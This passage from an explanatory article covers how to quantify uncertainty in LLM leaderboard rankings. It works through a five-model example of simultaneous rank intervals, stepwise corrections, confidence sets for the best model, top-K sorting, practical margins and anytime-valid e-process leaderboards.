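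Current leaderboards can have wide rank intervals too. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the top model's possible ranks ran from 1 to 29, and the top five models averaged 27 possible ranks each. These intervals are unlikely to be wide because of a correction for too many pairs. If errors are equal and independent, Arena's overlap rule separates two models when their difference exceeds 2.77 times its standard error, which is about the right threshold for controlling false positives across all pairs among five models.

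### Is the caution worth it?

In Huang and Gu's simulation with half the answers observed, the critical value would be about 5.5 if the errors were equal and independent. Using 1.96 instead would shrink the average rank interval from 590 positions to roughly 210. On the same assumptions, about 1,000 of the 1.8 million pairs this put in order would be in the wrong order, or only one in 1,800, but the analyst couldn't tell which ones.

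Someone studying broad trends across thousands of models may accept a thousand wrongly ordered pairs. The simultaneous guarantee is more useful when even one wrongly ordered pair would be a serious problem, or when readers will pick out the most striking comparisons.

Chetverikov and colleagues describe a stepwise procedure that lowers the critical value once some pairs have been settled, which can narrow the rank intervals when there are few models. In the five-model example, six pairs pass the first threshold of 2.73. The threshold for the remaining four is at most 2.49, and C's lead over D and D's lead over E both pass it with z = 2.55. The threshold for the last two is at most 2.24, and A's lead over B passes it with z = 2.26. The rank intervals are then as narrow as those from separate comparisons, while the chance of any wrong order stays at about 5%. With 2,000 models the gain would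 be small, because some 589,000 pairs would still be unsettled after the first step.

### Claims that need less evidence

Many decisions don't need a full ranking. An evaluator choosing one model may only want a set that contains the best one. To build it, the evaluator tests each model against all its rivals and drops it if any rival is reliably better. The set misses the best model only if the test wrongly drops that model, so mistakes about the others don't affect whether the best one is included.

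In the five-model example, each test involves four one-sided comparisons, so the critical value is 2.16 and a model is excluded if it trails another by at least 0.31. B trails A by 0.32 and is excluded, as are C, D and E. The confidence set for the best model therefore contains only A, even though the single-step rank intervals for all models allowed either A or B to be first. *Locally minimax optimal confidence sets for the best model* (2025) develops such sets for models whose errors are strongly correlated, as they can be when similar models answer the same items.

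Another modest claim is that a model is among the top few. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) sorts models into those certainly in the top K, those certainly outside it and those unresolved. With the intervals for all five models at once, A and B are certainly in the top three, E is certainly outside it, and C and D are unresolved.

The same calculation limits the possible regret from picking A. B trails A by 0.32, and the corrected interval extends 0.39 to either side, so B could be better than A by at most 0.07. The other models are reliably worse than A, so an evaluator who picks A gives up at most 0.07 in ability. If 0.07 is too small to matter in practice, the evaluator doesn't need to settle the order of A and B.

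A margin can also prevent a leaderboard from reporting trivial differences. The evaluator tests whether A's lead is above a value fixed in advance, rather than above zero. This takes more evidence for each pair, but a positive result supports a stronger claim. With the correction for all pairs, six of the ten gaps in the example are reliably above zero, but only four are reliably above 0.2.

In their MMLU analysis, Neuhof and Benjamini set the margin at two percentage points of accuracy. With that margin, the 15 models' rank intervals overlapped even when each answer was counted as a separate unit, so many statistically clear differences were too small to matter by that standard.

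Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, build a leaderboard by drawing an arrow from one model to another only if the first is reliably better by more than a set margin. If A beats B and B beats C by more than 2 points each, A must beat C by more than 4. Two models are left unordered if no chain of arrows leads from one to the other.

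A leaderboard that recalculates its intervals after every run risks a new error each time. Gao and colleagues' method limits the probability of ever drawing a wrong arrow, however often the evaluator looks at the results. This requires independent runs, and runs with different random seeds may not be independent if, for example, they share a cache.

In a test of ten models on GSM8K, 9 of the 20 single-run rankings differed from the ranking over all 20 runs. All the reversals were among three closely matched models. Gao and colleagues' method settled 41 of the 45 pairs after two runs. This ranking is much clearer than Huang and Gu's, but it covers only ten models. It also concerns their expected scores on the same fixed questions, so it leaves out the error from drawing new questions.
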